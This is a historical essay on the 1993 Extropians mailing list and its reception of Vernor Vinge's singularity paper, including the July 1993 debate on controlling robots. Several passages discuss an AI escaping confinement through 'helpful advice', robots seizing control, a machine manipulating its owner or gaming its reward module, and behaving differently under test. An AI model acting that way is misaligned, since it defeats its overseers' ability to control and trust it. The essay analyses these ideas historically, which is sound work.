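# The Extropians mailing list in 1993 and Vinge's singularity

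## The mailing list in 1993 and what survives of it

The Extropians mailing list was a private email group, started in 1991, where technologists, economists and science-fiction readers argued about the far future. It belonged to a small movement around Max More, a philosopher who had moved from Oxford to Los Angeles in 1987 for a doctorate at the University of Southern California. In March 1993 Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium that superhuman intelligence would probably arrive within thirty years and end the human era. He called that point the Singularity. List members debated many of the same prospects that summer, and some of their emails survive.

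More's magazine, *Extropy*, first appeared in 1988. Reboil's wiki entry, *Extropy*, records 17 issues up to 1996 and names several list members among the writers. More and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, founded the Extropy Institute in 1990, according to *The Subculture*, a history of the milieu, and the Institute ran the list. More used "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. His Extropian Principles of August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reposted, open with "boundless expansion", meaning more intelligence, more personal power and an unlimited lifespan. The politics were mostly libertarian. McClellan (1995) reported in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, that Extropians wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. But one contributor to the list in July 1993 called himself "only barely Extropian"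 and was curious to try living under Danish taxes.

Robin Hanson, later an economist, wrote that month that people on the list seemed to share, more or less, a vision of the future that included artificial intelligence, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), space colonies and private law. He also named uploading and nanotechnology, terms that members used constantly and seldom defined. Uploading means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer so that the mind runs there. Nanotechnology, to members, meant machines that build objects atom by atom, as the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed. One application they discussed was the cell-repair machine, a device small enough to travel through living tissue and mend it from inside.

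### How the list worked

Members of an email list of this kind sent messages to a single address, and software on the host computer mailed a copy to every subscriber. People who did not want dozens of separate emails a day could instead receive a digest, one long email in which the software combined many messages under a table of contents. The 1993 messages survive as digests.

Perry Metzger, a programmer, started the list and soon handed it over, as More (1996) recalled in a message about its history. By July 1993 Harry Shapiro was running it for the Institute on hardware that the Free Software Foundation provided at MIT. In his notice at the head of the Extropians Digest (1993) of 17 July, he lists the addresses for posting, joining and complaining, and begs members to avoid long quotations. Shapiro also had some power over the conversation. During a moratorium on discussing rituals and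 self-conditioning, one member asked for the thread to wait until late the next week, and another explained that he had sent his last reply before seeing the announcement. The mail headers gave the year as 373 P.N.O., counting from 1620, when Francis Bacon published his *Novum Organum*.

That digest runs to 70,026 bytes and covers about 20 hours. Its two dozen or so messages include seven on a play-money market, three on the biggest problems ahead, a job advertisement, and a long paper from the American Dietetic Association on vegetarian diets. Later digests are smaller, and their size is a poor measure of how much mail the list received in a day. The Extropians Digest of 27 July 1993 has 57,660 bytes from only about four hours of messages, while the Extropians Digest of 1 August 1993 has 51,408 bytes from most of a day. The software may simply have closed a digest once it passed 50,000 bytes,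 or roughly eight thousand words. Some days certainly had more than one digest. About 20 hours separate the last message in the Extropians Digest of 26 July 1993 from the first in the next day's, and it is very unlikely that nobody posted in between.

About thirty people wrote in those four digests. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, had sent the list a draft book chapter on an age of robots. Hanson reviewed it at length and said that futurists' sloppiness about economics was one reason he wanted to study economics. Hal Finney, a programmer who worked on the early encryption program PGP, wrote about money and the philosophy of mind. Nick Szabo, later known for the idea of self-executing "smart contracts", argued about software copying, cell repair and the play-money market. Dave Krieger was drafting an article for *Extropy* on techniques for reprogramming one's own habits. Peter McCluskey, posting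 from a computer-science address at Brown University, wrote about whether uploading or artificial intelligence might arrive first. Metzger still posted often and bluntly.

It is harder to say how many people read them. *The Subculture* puts the whole Extropian community at "a couple hundred people" around 1990, but does not count the list's subscribers. Shapiro planned to move subscribers to new software in batches of 30 or 40 a day from 9 August, which weakly suggests that there were more than fifty. The nearest thing to official figures comes from the following year, when a member who signed himself NetSurfer (1994), in *Extropians List Statistics 5/23*, forwarded the list's weekly numbers to the Cypherpunks, a neighbouring list on cryptography and privacy. They show 24 messages from 21 people, 61,156 bytes in all, but leave out silent readers. The list was also much quieter by then, and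 the week's mail would barely have filled one digest the summer before. NetSurfer joked about how quiet it had become since one talkative member left.

In the summer of 1993 the complaint was instead that the list carried too much. Stanton McCandlish, himself a heavy poster, left at the end of July because it was taking too much of his time and disk space. He proposed, for about the fifth time by his own count, to split it into a strictly policed list for serious subjects and another for chatter. He compared finding anything useful in it to hunting for a physics book in a bin of romance novels and comics. The arguments about machine intelligence are similarly hard to find in the digests.

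Shapiro expected the new address to be extropians@extropy.org, though he warned members not to use it yet. The Extropians Digest of 9 August 1993, the day he had set for the move, still directed replies to the old machine at MIT, so the move had at best just begun. The list was operating from extropy.org by the time of the 1994 statistics. It is unclear whether subscribers were already paying in July 1993. Shapiro's notice from that month mentions no charge, but the guidelines of August 1998, headed *META* (1998), describe a long period when only Institute members and other paying subscribers could join, and date the end of the fee to a little over three years earlier.

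### The Hawthorne Exchange

The play-money market was the Hawthorne Exchange, or HEx, which Brian Holt Hawthorne, a software engineer, ran by email. Members traded shares in reputations, using a currency called the Thorne. A person could register under a short symbol and issue shares, usually 10,000. There were also symbols for absent people and for ideas. Each night the exchange mailed out a table listing each share's bid (the best standing offer to buy), ask (the best offer to sell) and last sale price. It calculated a "market value" by multiplying the last sale price by the number of shares outstanding.

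In the report for the night of 26 July, VINGE last traded at 0.20 Thornes and DRXLR, Drexler's symbol, at 2.00. Neither price had moved since the night before, when the Extropians Digest of 26 July carried a fuller table. A few of its rows show what sort of market this was:

| Symbol | Bid | Ask | Last sale | Shares outstanding | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEX (the exchange itself) | 100.00 | 125.00 | 100.00 | 3,168 | 316,800 |
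| HFINN (Finney) | 2.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 1,005 | 10,050 |
| MORE | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 3,500 | 5,250 |
| DRXLR | none | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2,246 | 4,492 |
| AI | none | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 |
| VINGE | none | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1,000 | 200 |

The exchange's valuations are poor evidence of what the list thought of people. Drexler was valued there at ten times as much as Vinge, and Finney at fifty times as much, but nobody had a standing offer to buy shares in Vinge or Drexler at any price. Shares in the exchange itself made up three-quarters of all the wealth on it.

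In mid-July, Szabo complained that several shares on the exchange were selling for over a thousand times their worth, and that prices mostly measured skill at price-fixing. Two brothers named Goebel had been openly pushing up their own prices and had told the exchange how they did it. Metzger denied fixing his own price and blamed thin trading. He wrote that most people still owned nearly all the shares in themselves, so there was often no real bid or ask. Hawthorne was already drafting new rules, which he said predated the Goebels' experiment.

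Finney's objection, sent on 26 July, was more fundamental, because better rules would not have answered it. He argued that share prices would track reputations only because the exchange had told everyone they would. If everybody believed this, they would buy shares in people they respected, and prices would reflect reputations. But if prices drifted a little, traders would begin to doubt the link and follow the prices instead. That would push prices further off, and with nothing outside the market to pull them back, they would eventually have no connection with reputation.

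Finney contrasted this with dollars. He had come to think that dollars have value because banks hold mortgage contracts that oblige them to hand over title to real property in return for enough dollars, regardless of how anyone feels about dollars that day. Some people hold instead that money has value only because everyone expects everyone else to accept it. Thornes and HEx shares had no such contracts behind them, and he predicted that the market would collapse as a result. Economists might dispute his theory of money, but his point about HEx does not depend on it.

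By the end of July another member, Tony Hamilton, was calling the exchange a failed experiment in which no one was investing. Craig Presson, who had been trying to auction shares in himself, answered that an overvalued Thorne and too small a money supply had spoiled the start, and that people should wait for the next phase, which would have built-in auctions. The 0.20 figure is therefore very weak evidence of how the list regarded Vinge, though it does show that someone thought he should be listed and that at least one sale took place.

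### The privacy rule and the archive

Shapiro also reminded readers in his notice that the list was private and that "messages must not be forwarded without their author's permission." Metzger added a similar line to the headers of his own mail. The rule let people speak with some confidence that their views would not get back to an employer, and More later confirmed that this had been one reason for it.

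It also nearly caused the record of the list to be lost. When the Institute opened the list to the public in 1996, a newcomer asked where to find the old messages. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, replied that anything of value on the former list was "essentially lost", because whoever published it would need permission from a great many people or take the blame for not having asked. More (1996) agreed that no archive existed for the first five years and pointed to a new public archive, started a couple of weeks earlier.

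He meant a public archive. A week later More wrote that he had almost all the postings himself, mostly on floppy disks. Hanson had suggested that one volunteer collect everyone's private files and permissions, then run a program to remove messages and quotations from anyone who had not agreed. More backed the plan and on 23 August offered his files to whoever would take it on, but nothing seems to have come of it. Three years later Yudkowsky (1999), then a young member of the list, heard that nobody had archived the early years and compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him to relax, saying that he himself had practically everything since the list began "in 1991 or 1992" and believed at least a couple of other people did too.

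The public record still starts in 1996. Turing Church's *The extropian roots of cryptoeconomics*, by Giulio Prisco, a long-standing member, describes one archive covering 1996 to 2003, another from October 2003 onward, and complete scans of the magazine. Prisco also quotes Finney, who in 2006 still considered much of the early discussion lost. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a searchable edition published in 2026, holds 256,000 messages and uses the same later archives. A few messages from the old list appear among the Cypherpunks' messages, according to the notes to the *cypherpunk mailing list archive parser*.

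The 1993 digests survived separately. They are on a website that also hosts the pages of hplusroadmap, a chat group Bryan Bishop founded for transhumanist engineering projects. The headers of the 26 and 27 July digests show delivery to more@usc.edu, and the files are in folders with names like "disk-16", which fits More's description of his floppies. The digests therefore very probably come from his collection, but it is unclear how they reached the open web or whether anyone asked the writers first. The digests that can be dated run from 17 July to 9 August 1993, with gaps. Vinge had spoken in Ohio at the end of March, so they don't include anything members wrote to each other in the first weeks after his talk.

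## Vinge's paper and how it reached the list

Vinge gave his talk at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center held at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The organisers wanted far-term ideas and chose four keynote speakers who had each done important work in two different fields. According to the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), Moravec was another of the four.

### From better hardware to a runaway

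*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) began with four ways people might create something more intelligent than themselves. Researchers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large computer network might wake up, together with its users, as a single superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user counts as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, though the first three depend largely on better hardware and so could easily fail together.

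Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, mainly because hardware had improved steadily for decades. Charles Platt, a science-fiction writer, had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. A deadline of "within thirty years" moves later each time someone repeats it, so Vinge also gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

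Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect a human-equivalent machine before computers matched the brain's raw power. He also thought the software would be tricky to write and would involve many false starts, so he expected the first self-aware machines to arrive only when hardware was already substantially more powerful than the brain.

Minds of this kind would speed up progress, including progress in building minds, so each generation would be more intelligent than the last and arrive sooner. I. J. Good, a British statistician, had described this loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Vinge added an analogy from evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each possibility has to be tried out in the real world. People can simulate possibilities in their heads, which is thousands of times faster for many problems.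 Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people have left the other animals.

Vinge thought this would probably happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters". He described the world "a month or two (or a day or two)" later as post-human, and mentioned a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours. People later called such a rapid passage from human-level to vastly superhuman machines a fast takeoff.

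The paper is weakest on how fast the change would happen. Vinge admitted that he had only analogies for what would follow, and his main one was the rise of humankind, which was sudden only by the standards of evolution. The analogy is a fair reason to think that a new kind of mind could change the pace of events enormously. But it doesn't show whether the change would take a day, a month or a century, and he offered no calculation that would.

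### How it might not happen

Vinge also set out how he might be wrong. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had argued in different ways that running a program could never be enough to produce a mind. He gave more space to the question of hardware, which had divided participants at an August 1992 workshop on building a machine that thinks, held by the computer company Thinking Machines. One minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the gap might be as large as a factor of ten billion. The majority accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would catch up in ten to forty years.

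If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a common rule of thumb, a thousandfold gap takes about ten doublings to close, or 15 years, from 1992 to 2007. A ten-billionfold gap takes about 33 doublings, or 50 years, from 1992 to 2042. Moravec's range runs from 2002 to 2032, and Vinge's dates fall just inside it.

But Vinge thought the larger gap might prevent the Singularity, not just delay it. Each improvement in hardware makes the next design more complicated, so engineers would eventually need to automate the design work. If they couldn't, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. There would be very powerful computers, but nothing would ever wake up. He thought people would probably regard this as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

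### Bans, confinement and rules

Vinge thought that if the Singularity was possible, nobody could prevent it, because every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage. A country that banned such advances would only ensure that someone else got them first. He believed progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. The paper does not consider whether frightened governments might make an agreement and check each other's compliance, so his claim is more an assertion about human rivalry than an argument.

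In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler accepted that superhuman machines were coming but hoped that people could still use them safely, either by keeping a machine behind physical barriers and examining its results before using them, or by building rules into it. Vinge rejected both safeguards.

Vinge argued against confinement by asking his readers to imagine being locked in their homes, with only limited data access to jailers who think a million times more slowly. He wrote that over a period of years the prisoner could surely think of "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

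One day for the jailers is a million days for the prisoner, or about 2,740 years. Five years of planning would take less than three minutes of the jailers' time. If a jailer took ten seconds to answer a question, the prisoner would wait almost four months for the reply.

The arithmetic shows only that the confined machine would have plenty of time to think, not that it could escape. Its advice matters more, because people would keep such a machine in order to use its answers, and every answer they act on gives it some influence outside. They could check each answer first, as Drexler proposed, but they would be checking work with centuries of thought behind it. Ignoring all its advice would be much safer, but then they would have no reason to keep the machine.

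Vinge called this prisoner "weakly superhuman" because it is a human-like mind that merely runs faster. He guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, though three weeks would be about 57,000 years for the prisoner. A strongly superhuman mind would be better in kind, but he found it hard to say what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would ever reach a human insight. If confinement fails against a weakly superhuman mind, it is unlikely to hold a strongly superhuman one.

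Vinge thought built-in rules, like Isaac Asimov's laws for the robots in his stories, would fail for another reason. Rules strict enough to be safe would also make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so people competing with each other would prefer the more dangerous machine. His argument against a ban also assumes that competition always wins, so anyone who doubts that premise can doubt both arguments. His argument against confinement does not depend on it. Moravec's chapter relied on built-in laws too, and list members attacked them that July.

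Vinge still called Asimov's dream wonderful. A willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner could satisfy the owner's every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time free. He added that one of his wishes might be to become such a being.

Vinge wrote that if all these measures failed, the human race might die out, though he did not think that was necessarily the worst outcome. A post-human world would still have uses for minds of about human ability, for example as components inside larger minds or in machines that process signals. Some might be very human-like but so devoted to a single task that people of his time would have considered them insane, and these might be the nearest thing to humans left. Vinge mentioned a rule he remembered from Good, that you should treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you, but he found it hard to say what a superior being would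 gain by following it.

### Intelligence amplification

Vinge believed that people could still influence how the Singularity began, and he spent much of the paper on a route he hoped would be safer, which he called intelligence amplification. This meant reaching superhuman ability by improving people, networks and interfaces instead of building a separate machine mind. He argued that it was already happening, mostly unrecognised, and that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. He also thought it was much easier than pure AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind.

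Vinge proposed letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments, and designing software that would make groups more effective than their individual members. He expected most from the internet, which was improving fastest and might bring on the Singularity before anything else did. Direct links to the brain were further off. A connection carrying only 100 bits per second would help stroke victims. One through the optic nerve might carry about a million, but it would need a huge web of electrodes, placed very precisely. Because adding such a web to a finished brain seemed extremely difficult, he suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around it.

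By the end of his list of projects for amplifying human intelligence, Vinge was no longer sure that having people take part in the change themselves would make it safer. A colleague who read the draft had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also made people treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one that grew out of a human. Vinge was fairly certain only that these projects deserved attention and might provide more options.

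Even the best outcome troubled Vinge, for reasons that bear directly on the unlimited lifespan in More's Extropian Principles. After a few thousand years, a mind that never grew would resemble a tape loop more than a person, while one that kept growing would eventually have so little in common with the person it started from that it might feel no kinship with them. Vinge thought much of what people value, including knowledge and memory, could survive this, but he was less confident about the self.

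### The versions, and where the idea came from

NASA printed the paper in its Conference Publication 10129, beginning on page 11. *Whole Earth Review*, a Californian magazine about tools and ideas, ran a slightly changed, eight-page version in its Winter 1993 issue. A reposted copy of Vinge's *Technological Singularity* includes an introduction by the issue's guest editor, who wrote that the idea had haunted him since he read Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), and that Vinge revised the NASA paper in response to his request for an article.

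Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), without that introduction, is also very probably the magazine text. It has the same forecast and main steps of argument as the NASA paper. Vinge cut Good's rule about inferiors, the willing slave, Bear's picture of the change happening within hours, and a reference to the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*. He also removed the suggestion that the internet might reach the Singularity first, and shortened the story of the prisoner, who now just finds "a way to escape". That is a loss, because the prisoner's advice explained how a machine with no hands might get out.

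By 1993 the idea was at least ten years old. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge calls a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". He traced the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, who spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "singularity" in human history, although Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary technical progress.

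Some members of the list knew the idea from fiction. Finney told the list in September 1998 that he had first encountered it in *Marooned in Realtime*, whose characters are in suspended animation during the Singularity and return to an Earth without people. He understood the novel's Singularity to be the result of a telepathy-like technology that joined people into a group mind, with little role for advanced AI. He did not say when he read the book, but a member who knew only the novel could have talked about the Singularity in 1993 without meaning runaway machine intelligence.

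### What the list made of it

No message about the paper has been found in the list's 1993 traffic. The table of contents of the Extropians Digest of 17 July lists no thread on it. In the digest of 26 July, Vinge's name appears only as a share symbol on the Hawthorne Exchange. A digest from the afternoon of 27 July does not mention him, although its writers discuss robots, enslaved AIs and whether a computer can understand Chinese.

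The paper was news in April and again at the end of the year, when *Whole Earth Review* printed it. The dated digests all come from a few weeks in between, so they don't show that members were indifferent. Moravec had been on the same programme as Vinge and was posting to the list that July, so he very probably knew about the talk. It is unclear whether he or anyone else passed the paper on, and these messages contain no evidence that the list received it with enthusiasm.

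The word "Singularity", at least, was in use. Mike Price, a British member who posted in the digest of 26 July, put "a post-Singularity phase change" in the title of an essay on faster-than-light travel that he dated June 1993. In that essay, *Traversable Wormholes*, Price (1993) wrote that people "often dubbed" the coming change the Singularity, so he was not introducing the term. This doesn't show that he had seen Vinge's paper.

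Five years later, the list held an organised discussion of Vinge's idea. Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, complained that conversations about it wandered too much for anyone to test it properly. He asked 34 people for comments, received 13, and opened a discussion on the list from 6 to 20 September 1998, with Vinge taking part. Hanson doubted that change would come as fast as Vinge expected. He argued that a machine that thinks faster makes some kinds of work cheaper, which raises output once but doesn't make it keep growing faster. Improving a mind may also get harder as designers use up the easy improvements. He noted that computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without making hardware improve any faster. Max More accepted that people would eventually build human-level AI, but doubted that vastly superhuman minds would follow at once,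 because a very fast thinker would still have to wait for experiments and deal with slower people and companies. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", and thought large gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

Vinge answered by reducing his idea to two claims, that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence and that the progress that followed would be harder to understand than any in the past. Neither claim included a timescale of days or months. Hanson gave up on a focused debate, concluding that Vinge had strong opinions about timing but would not defend them. Vinge still ranked a "very hard takeoff" as the most likely outcome. He ranked no Singularity at all as the second most likely, because people might never learn to manage very complex software.

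### The forecast in late 2026

Nothing like the Singularity happened before 2005, and as of December 2026, four years remain in the period Vinge predicted. AI systems now outperform experts at some kinds of intellectual work but still need people for others, so whether any machine already fits his description depends on how much of human intelligence it has to exceed.

Vinge expected the runaway only once superhuman minds were driving progress, so AI's skill at particular tasks does not show whether he was right. Hanson's doubt about speed also applies. If design work gets harder as the designers improve, AI could do more and more of it without any runaway.

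## The July 1993 debate on robots, control and takeover

On 16 July 1993, Hanson asked the list which future problems its members should worry about most. He thought they had an advantage in seeing what might go wrong because they took seriously technologies that most people ignored. He suggested judging each problem by how severe it was, how many people it would affect, how likely it was and how soon it would come. He excluded the end of the universe because it was too far off for anyone to do much about it. His twenty examples, in the Extropians Digest of 17 July, include nuclear war, "igniting the sun", "insolent AI" and "upload wage competition", meaning that copied minds might compete with people for work.

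The first replies were about jobs. Rich Walker, who worked in robotics, imagined machines replacing about 90% of the workforce in most countries during the first 15 years of "real" robotics, while the owners kept the profits. Half-joking, he suggested buying a private security firm. Edward O'Connell, who wrote science fiction, expected an underclass of people whom nobody would employ. He did not believe others on the list who had told him that automation always creates new jobs. Members were still answering Hanson's question ten days later, when one said he worried about the growing power of the state. By then Moravec had described a much more detailed future for them to debate.

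### Moravec's age of robots

Moravec had posted chapter 4 of a book that he expected Bantam to publish early in 1994. The posting is missing because no digest from between 17 and 26 July has turned up. *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1993), a version dated June on his university's website, contains most of what other members quoted but lacks a passage on controlling the weather, so the list probably received a longer text. The Extropy Institute later printed *The Age of Robots* (Moravec, 1994) in the proceedings of its first conference.

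Moravec thought reasoning was easier for machines than seeing and moving. Animals' eyes and limbs had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, but abstract thought had evolved over perhaps less than a hundred thousand. Computers built at Carnegie Mellon, his university, already played chess at grandmaster level, while robots could barely find the pieces and move them. He therefore expected robotics to retrace the evolution of animal minds over four generations of general-purpose robots, whose computing power he measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

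| Generation | Period | MIPS | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving around and handling everyday objects |
| Second | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning on the job |
| Third | 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Simulating its surroundings |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | 3,000,000 | Human | Reasoning about the simulation |

Moravec based his comparison with people on the retina. He estimated that a computer would need a billion computations per second to detect edges and motion as well as the retina does, and scaled this up to ten trillion for the whole brain, or about ten million MIPS. His figure for a human-class robot therefore looks too low by his own estimate. It also breaks the pattern in the table, where power otherwise rises about thirtyfold each decade, so it may be missing a zero.

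The earliest of these robots would follow fixed programs and repeat their mistakes. By the 2010s, robots would also have conditioning programs, which make an action more likely after success and less likely after failure. A robot of the 2020s could rehearse a task many times in simulation before trying it, or learn by watching a person. By the 2030s, an owner could give a robot a purpose as general as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot", and it would work out the steps. Robots would then start designing their successors.

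Moravec thought robots would become cheap enough to end most paid work long before that. People might go on earning money by amusing each other, but he argued that service workers depend on customers who earn money in farming and manufacturing, and robots doing those jobs would not buy services such as haircuts. In the extreme case, warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Shareholders would still receive dividends, so society might become like a feudal one, with robots as the serfs and a few hereditary owners at the top. Moravec expected voters to refuse this and tax the robot industries. He proposed distributing the money through social security by gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth.

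This would work only if the robots kept paying. Moravec proposed denying them the vote and building the law into the companies they ran. Powerful reasoning programs would make each company's plans, but much simpler conditioning programs would determine which outcomes counted as desirable. The conditioning programs would contain an elaborate version of Asimov's laws, perhaps all of corporate law, including human rights. Companies might interpret these laws creatively, so people would need to tune them for a while to make them work as intended. Other clauses would make law-abiding companies act together against outlaws, split up any company that grew too large, and limit the powers that companies could sell to people.

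In Moravec's scenario, anyone who wanted to become much more powerful than a human would have to leave Earth, giving up legal protection and income in return for a severance payment. He called these emigrants "Exes", along with robot companies in space whose parent firms had failed. Ex-humans would have no built-in laws. Ex-companies would start with them, but the laws would matter less and less as the companies redesigned themselves without human voters to direct the changes. Exes would trade, merge and compete without limit, and one that fell behind its neighbours would probably be eaten, its matter and useful thoughts put to another's purposes. He expected reputation to restrain them somewhat, because beings that live indefinitely and remember billions of others have good reason not to cheat.

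### Hanson's review and Moravec's concession

Hanson reviewed the chapter on 25 July, in a message included in the Extropians Digest of 26 July. He was not worried about a lack of customers, because he expected the robots' owners to spend what their robots earned. Moravec had made the same point about shareholders, but the two disagreed about people who owned little.

Hanson thought that people could protect themselves by diversifying. If robots made labour cheap, someone whose only asset was the ability to work would lose heavily, while someone who also owned shares in many industries would lose wages but gain dividends. In a later message headed *Re: Upload Economics*, Hanson set out the reasoning step by step for competition from copied minds. In standard models, competition gives the winners more than it takes from the losers, so the winners could in principle compensate everyone else.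 Governments seldom arrange this, but people can arrange it privately by owning a small share of whatever might win.

Moravec replied on 26 July that not everyone would be a "forward looking go-getter", and that even clever people make mistakes or have bad luck. He asked how someone with worthless labour and a failed investment could reduce the inequality. Hanson's argument does not solve this problem, because diversification works only for people who have something to invest and invest it before their wages collapse. Others would still need the kind of transfer Moravec proposed. Hanson was sure that most people on the list would not advocate such "socialism".

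In a companion message about why rich people work, Hanson distinguished wealth that makes each hour of work more productive, as better tools do, from wealth that produces goods whether or not its owner works. He labelled the second kind S, for "slave", and concluded that people should do little work if S is much greater than T, their total time. Another member objected that this compared time with something that wasn't time, but the comparison makes sense if S is measured in the hours of labour that this wealth replaces.

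Suppose that output is proportional to L + S, where L is the hours the owner works and S is the hours of labour that robots replace, and that people try to maximise output multiplied by free time. They then work L = (T − S)/2 hours, where T is their waking hours. With 16 waking hours and no robots, a person works 8 hours a day. Robots that replace 8 hours of labour reduce this to 4, and robots that replace 16 reduce it to none. Better tools alone leave it at 8, which fits Hanson's observation that people in modern economies keep working although they are far richer than ancient slave owners.

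Hanson's most serious objection was that Moravec had described a peaceful, regulated Earth next to a solar system of unrestrained competition. If people could build laws into robots on Earth, he asked, why wouldn't they do the same in space? And if competition eliminated slow, regulated societies in space, why would the one on Earth survive? He suspected that Moravec was torn between two visions of the future and had assigned one to Earth and the other to space.

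Moravec largely conceded. He wrote in the Extropians Digest of 27 July that in the "easiest future" robots would seize control at the first opportunity and biology would be "a dead duck". His chapter described how people might hold out a little longer through clever engineering of robots and society. He thought Earth's welfare state was organised enough to defend the planet for a while, but could make little headway against the wild life outside. Even if the built-in laws worked, therefore, they would only delay a takeover. Vinge had been more pessimistic, because he expected competition to favour, from the start, machines without such rules.

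Less than half an hour later, Moravec posted part of chapter 5, which describes how the delay ends. The Exes rebuild matter into ever better computers, and each gain in mental power speeds up the next. Their territory becomes a bubble of computation that expands at nearly the speed of light, and the robots defending Earth are helpless against it. Moravec thought people might survive this, because the new minds might keep simulations of everything they absorbed. By his calculation, the matter in one human body could in principle store 10^45 bits, while the whole human population and its surroundings would need only about 10^28. The calculation does not show whether such minds would want to keep people.

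### Rewards, buttons and trained networks

Moravec had also explained on the list how to make a robot want to serve its owner. His original message is missing, but on 26 July McCluskey quoted the main steps of the exchange, in another part of the Extropians Digest of 27 July. Moravec wrote that if a robot had a conditioning system like a higher animal's, its builders would only need to add detectors that rewarded it internally for doing what they wanted and punished it for breaking taboos.

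A member who signed himself fnerd replied that the simplest version was a button under the owner's control. He thought this would fail because the owner, the button and the slave would become a single system. If the slave had most of the intelligence in that system, the owner would become a small part of it. A very intelligent machine could learn what makes its owner press the button and arrange for that to happen, so the machine would effectively decide when the button was pressed.

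Moravec answered that the conditioning system was a program inside the robot, not a button for the owner to press. The robot would feel good when its "psychology module" inferred that the owner was happy. But the reward would depend on the module's output, so the robot could still get more reward by changing what the owner wants, or by misleading the module, than by serving the owner well. Moravec's own chapter supports fnerd on this point. In it, companies competing for customers build detailed models of human psychology and manipulate people with subtle nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers", while obeying their built-in laws.

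In a reply that Edgar Swank quoted in the Extropians Digest of 1 August, fnerd asked who would train the module to give the right answers, and how anyone would program it with a subtle enough idea of what the owner wanted. Swank agreed that the owner's happiness was a dangerous goal. He preferred a robot compelled to follow orders, because an owner who foolishly ordered it to make him happy could at least cancel the order. He accepted that a clever robot might manipulate its owner into giving the orders it wanted, but thought the owner could ask it whether it had done so. This check depends on the robot answering honestly, and its honesty would have to come from the same conditioning that the question is supposed to check.

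McCluskey objected that all this depended on how people built the first intelligent machines. If researchers designed them by hand, as early AI researchers had tried to do, he could easily imagine keeping them enslaved. But he thought two other routes were more promising. One was uploading, and he thought uploaded people would clearly refuse to be slaves. The other was connectionism, training networks of simple connected units instead of writing out rules, combined with a lot of simulated evolution. He did not rule out building a conditioning system into such a network, but he thought it would take far more effort, and he could not think how anyone would verify "that it worked as intended". He also thought training had to reward independent thought throughout the system, which was partly incompatible with rewarding servility.

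Moravec had described a similar difficulty. The conditioning programs in the robots he predicted for the 2010s would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately", so manufacturers would have to test them in simulation. Such tests show how a robot behaves in the situations the testers think of, but not what it has learned to want. A robot that can model people might also behave differently when it recognises a test.

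Swank answered McCluskey by proposing a hybrid. Networks would handle vision, balance and speech, while a hand-written logical program directed them and carried all communication between them. People could then read one part of the machine. However, Swank also assigned natural language to the networks, and the program could act only on the information they supplied. The design would also fail if the hard parts of reasoning turned out to need training as well.

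McCluskey ended his message by returning to Hanson's question about big problems. He was most concerned that people would create AI harmful to the human race before he and his friends could upload. The machines might be hostile, or they might merely show the "indifference we show to ants". He gave no dates for either development.

### How soon and how fast

Others on the list doubted that the danger was close. Paul Whitmore had complained of a "near-luddite strain of anxiety" in the messages about competition with robots. He argued that people were far from running out of interesting problems and there would always be more possible goods than anyone could produce. If choosing between them became the bottleneck, people could specialise in choosing and be paid well for it. That depends on machines not becoming better at predicting what people want, but Moravec expected companies to become better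 at it.

Krieger, replying to Whitmore on 26 July, put himself at the sceptical end of opinion on AI. He thought that machines worth talking to would come eventually, but only once computers were as complex as the human brain, and that they would partly imitate its neural networks. His position was closer to Moravec's than it sounds, because Moravec also thought that intelligent machines depended on hardware matching the brain, which he expected within fifty years. Krieger gave no date, so it is unclear how much later he expected such machines. If he was right that they would partly imitate the brain, they would be the kind McCluskey thought hardest to control.

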